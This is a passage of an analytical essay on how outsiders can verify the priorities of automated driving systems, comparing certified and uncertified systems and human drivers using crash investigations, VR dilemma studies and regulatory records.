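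A driving system built as one large neural network may have no list of options to record. The only method left would then be to compare it with a ranked planner, which is less conclusive.

Publishing full logs would expose trade secrets and the movements of passengers and passers-by. A regulator or accredited laboratory could instead replay the logs in confidence and publish the number of failures at each step. The school-bus incidents after November 2025 would be good ones to replay first, to find out how many repeated the old ranking fault and how many followed a wrong answer from a remote worker.

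## Human drivers and uncertified systems

Human drivers produce no log of the manoeuvres they considered and rejected. Countries still let people drive, relying on a test beforehand, a legal duty of care on the road, and damages or punishment after a crash. None of these verifies in advance that a driver would prioritise a pedestrian's life over her own car.

### Licences, reasonable care and blame

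A driving test covers eyesight, knowledge of the rules and a short supervised drive. British examiners sometimes ask for an emergency stop, but they explain the signal first, so the exercise tests hard braking rather than the response to a surprise. Examiners do not stage situations in which the driver must choose between hitting a person and hitting a parked van.

A licence is also weak evidence of how someone will drive on a particular night. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford cars in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles and killed three people. Investigators ruled out licensing as a factor in both and blamed the Ford drivers' distraction, along with alcohol in the Philadelphia crash.

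Negligence law requires drivers to take the care that a reasonable person would, and English courts hold even learners to the standard of a competent driver. But this duty does not rank a driver's goals. A court would surely find that a reasonable driver would hit the van rather than the pedestrian, but it would make that finding after the event and on the facts of a single case.

Many common-law courts also make an allowance for sudden emergencies. A driver who faces a danger she did not create has to react only as well as a reasonable person would with no time to think, so a choice that looks wrong in hindsight may not be negligent. The allowance usually doesn't cover a driver who caused the emergency by speeding. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast et al., 2017) notes that people typically don't blame drivers, morally or legally,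 for bad choices made in a fraction of a second with incomplete knowledge. A company can't use this excuse for priorities it set in its car months earlier.

Sanctions come last, and they can take years. Prosecutors charged the Ford driver in Philadelphia with homicide while driving under the influence, and two years after the crash the case still had no trial date, according to Newsday. The threat of prosecution may stop a driver from drinking before a drive or picking up a phone, but it can hardly affect which way she steers in the last second before a crash.

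### How people react in the last second

At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian fifteen metres ahead in 1.1 seconds. Drivers typically take one to two seconds to start braking for something unexpected, so many would hit the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h, before any ranking of goals could affect their response. The automated car in the earlier example, with its half-second response, slows to 29 km/h before impact.

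Goodall notes that human drivers also have a narrow cone of vision and little experience of how the vehicle handles at its limits. At highway speeds, braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone, but drivers in an emergency tend only to brake, and those who swerve may lose control.

The NTSB's two reconstructions include four drivers who approached stopped cars at night. In San Antonio, the driver of a Chevrolet changed lanes just in time, and the Ford behind hit the stopped car at 75 mph. In Philadelphia, a Hyundai driver swerved around two stopped cars, then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford behind struck the stopped cars at 72 mph. Neither Ford driver braked or steered, according to the recorded data.

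Two of the four drivers did nothing. This does not show how often drivers freeze, because the NTSB chose these crashes for their hands-free systems. It also does not show which goal the drivers put first, because the Ford drivers did not respond to the hazard at all and so never weighed one goal against another.

Naturalistic studies, in which researchers fit ordinary people's cars with sensors and record their daily driving, avoid that selection but make it hard to determine drivers' motives. Goodall describes one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which some drivers deliberately approached a stopped queue at high speed and then moved abruptly into an empty turning lane. In the sensor data this often looked the same as a near-crash, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm.

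### Choices in a virtual car

Virtual reality lets researchers set up the conflict themselves. Sütfeld and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car and placed an obstacle in each of two lanes ahead. The obstacles were objects, animals, people or groups, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. They had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others.

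When participants had four seconds to choose, a model that gave each obstacle a single fixed value predicted 91.6% of their choices. A simpler model with five ordered categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) predicted 91.2%. The participants therefore mostly followed an order close to the German commission's.

When participants had one second, the simpler model's accuracy fell to 80.5%. In trials where one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle 2.8% of the time when they had four seconds and 12.0% when they had one. A driver with the higher error rate would fail about 36 runs of a 300-run track test, even with faultless priorities. Sütfeld and colleagues see this inconsistency as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms.

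*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017; final version 2019) reports a similar experiment with 189 people. When one lane held one adult and the other held either two or six, only 7 participants drove into the larger group. When the choice was between one adult and four, 12 did. Most participants spared the younger person when ages differed, and they were only slightly more reluctant to hit someone on a pavement than someone on the road.

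In another set of trials, one lane led over a cliff. The results best fitted a rule under which drivers sacrifice themselves once at least five other people are in danger, although about half of the participants did so consistently even for the smallest groups. These results may overstate drivers' willingness to sacrifice themselves, because participants in virtual reality were in no real danger. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group for that reason, expecting only injuries.

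Presenting traffic dilemmas in virtual reality rather than in writing may have little effect on people's choices. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written surveys of the same kind of dilemma and found only minor differences in choices. Participants found it easier to imagine themselves in the virtual scenes, rating this 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.2 for text.

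### Trading risk for time

Drivers don't put life strictly first in ordinary traffic either. Anyone who speeds to arrive earlier accepts a slightly higher chance of killing someone. The Ford in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Compared with driving at the limit, that saves 30 seconds per mile and gives the car more than two and a half times the kinetic energy.

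An impaired driver at three in the morning is an extreme case of this trade-off, but manufacturers have built milder versions into their products. Ford's speed-limit-aware cruise control lets the driver choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving automation system whose developer had programmed it to roll through stop signs illegally at up to 5.6 mph. Presumably the developer was copying a common human habit.

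Koopman and Widen concede that people make all the mistakes they describe in automated vehicles, but the legal response differs. A police officer who sees a rolling stop can fine one driver, who may do it again. When a company writes the rolling stop into software, a regulator can identify the rule and have it removed from every car.

### When a human supervises the system

Most uncertified systems on American roads are driver-assistance systems. The driver remains responsible, so the manufacturer promises much less than it would for a driverless car. This arrangement depends on the driver paying attention.

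Goodall reports that people driving semi-automated cars on a test track turned their heads away and did tasks such as reading more often than a control group did. The NTSB cites a study in which drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%.

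Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and issues a warning after five continuous seconds of looking away. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car travels 167 metres in that time. A brief glance ahead restarts the timer, so a driver can look mostly at a screen without triggering the warning. American road designers recommend that drivers travelling at 100 km/h have 200 to 400 metres, or about 7 to 14 seconds, to notice an unusual situation and respond.

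Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that at such speeds the sensors more often mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and that braking suddenly for no reason affects the surrounding traffic. Drivers could not have guessed this cutoff, and Ford did not mention it in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, stayed on in both cars but did not respond, and Ford would not have expected it to in those conditions.

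Whether this is a bad ranking of goals depends on why Ford chose the cutoff. If Ford wanted to spare customers annoying jolts, it put comfort above life. If it judged that automatic braking would cause more deaths through false alarms than it prevented, it was weighing one risk to life against another. The cutoff is consistent with either reason, and only Ford's data on false alarms and rear-end crashes could settle the question.

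Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns what Ford designed the system to do. The board named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It listed the system's inability to respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, and Ford's poor integration of speed control as one in the Philadelphia crash. It also found that the United States has no federal guidelines for designing such systems and does not require them to record what they did before a crash.

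Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also leaves responsibility with the driver. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and driving the wrong way. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

An older investigation concerns what FSD does when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency also suspects that Tesla under-reported crashes because of limits in its internal data. In March 2026 the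 agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis. According to Chakraborty (2026), the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and is required before a recall.

All of these findings are about perception, warnings or inattentive drivers, so they don't show that FSD ranks its goals badly.

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and therefore no human supervisor. Tesla itself certified that the car meets federal equipment standards. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for that claim (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable, but does not cover how the car ranks its goals.

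### Kits and altered software

Owners can also install driving software that the carmaker never tested. Openpilot, the driver-assistance system whose lane detection Jackson and colleagues checked, runs on a device that owners add to ordinary cars. Its code is public, so anyone can change it. Even thorough testing of a release by the original developer doesn't cover a modified version on a car with different brakes.

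Unlike a sealed system, public code lets an outsider look for a ranking of goals. That advantage disappears if a neural network without an explicit ranking chooses the vehicle's path.

Some owners leave the software's priorities unchanged but bypass the safeguards. They hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects a hand, which removes the supervision that the manufacturer relied on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States now tests whether systems resist this trick.

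### Why outsiders cannot identify a good ranking

An uncertified system may rank its goals perfectly, and its developer may even have proved that the program follows the ranking. But outsiders mostly see ordinary trips, which reveal nothing about the ranking.

Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that the ranking is good. A million uneventful trips leave those odds where they were. Now suppose that a good ranking always resolves a conflict correctly and a bad one does so half the time. After $k$ conflicts, all resolved correctly, the probability that the ranking is good is

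$$\frac{1}{1+0.5^k}$$

which is 67% after one conflict and 97% after five. So a handful of well-documented conflicts would be worth more than any amount of quiet mileage. But companies tend to keep the necessary records private.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal crashes involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described another fatal crash with a redacted report. Certification doesn't necessarily make such information public. Popa notes that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is also sealed, so the public can learn from an approval that an authority reviewed the system, but not what it found.

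Regulators can demand more information, but the process is slow. Twenty months after opening its visibility investigation, NHTSA was still asking Tesla under which conditions FSD stays engaged, under which it hands control to the driver, and how long each step takes. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026) also asks for pictures of the path the software planned before each crash and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

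Members of the public have much less evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about Tesla's robotaxis based on three links to video footage. If accurate, the footage can show that a car was speeding, but not whether the software missed the sign or recognised it and gave priority to keeping up with traffic.

### Certified systems, uncertified systems and people compared

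| Driver | What is promised | Who checked it | Evidence available | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified driverless system, EU | Life first and no unreasonable risk | A national authority or its testing organisation | Audits and scenario tests, largely confidential; no proof of the ranking required | Manufacturer is responsible; authority can withdraw approval |
| Uncertified driverless system, US | Compliance with equipment standards, plus whatever the company claims | No federal body before use; some states issue permits | Crash rates, recall reports and private logs | Investigation, recall, damages |
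| Uncertified driver assistance, US | Help for a driver who stays responsible | No public body before use | Crash reports, some redacted, and official investigations | Driver may face charges; regulator can seek a recall |
| Aftermarket kit or altered software | Whatever its developer states | Usually nobody, for the particular car and version | Users' reports and sometimes public code | Driver answers first |
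| Human driver | Reasonable care | An examiner, for skill and knowledge | Driving record, and studies of other people | Damages, prosecution, loss of licence |

No row includes a verified ranking of goals. Human drivers can do without one because evidence about some people applies to others. If 182 of 189 participants steer away from the larger group, the next licence applicant will probably want to do so as well. With software, however, we can learn very little about one company's planner from a study of another's.

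### A stricter standard or an earlier launch

This difference is one reason to hold autonomous cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. Another is that engineers have time to consult research, public debate and the law. Sütfeld and colleagues add that the same algorithm may run in millions of cars, so a conflict that one driver will probably never meet is likely to occur somewhere in the fleet. A flaw in the software's priorities also affects everyone the fleet passes, rather than only the people around one driver.

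The opposing argument is that people die while regulators wait. At the 2023 US rate, human driving leads to 12.6 deaths per billion miles. If an automated fleet would drive a billion miles a year at half that rate, a one-year delay leads to 6.3 more deaths. If the company uses that year to bring the reduction to 60%, the improvement saves a further 1.3 lives a year. That offsets the deaths from the delay after five years, or never if the company could have made the same improvement with its cars already in service.

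The calculation assumes that the system is safer than human drivers, which a certifier has yet to establish. If the system would double the death rate, delaying it by a year saves 12.6 lives. The comparison also depends on what the cars replace. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than driving, so a robotaxi as safe as a human driver adds risk if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

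Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy* that demanding too much assurance may stifle innovation, while demanding too little puts the public at risk. They also argue that a lack of assurance causes delay, because it leads to longer development, more repairs after release and trouble getting insurance.

The delay from a stricter standard depends on what it requires. Proving a low death rate before launch would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and people would keep driving themselves in the meantime. Writing down a ranking of goals with its risk thresholds, and checking it in a few hundred staged conflicts, would take far less time. No country requires this much of a human driver, but the engineers have already had to make most of the choices involved, deliberately or not.

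The burden would be heaviest for learned systems with no explicit ranking, some of which may be the safest drivers. A regulator could exempt them from the written ranking and only require them to pass the staged conflicts, but it would then have weaker evidence about how they behave in other situations. For driver assistance, a first step such as printing Ford's 65 mph cutoff in the manual would have cost almost nothing.
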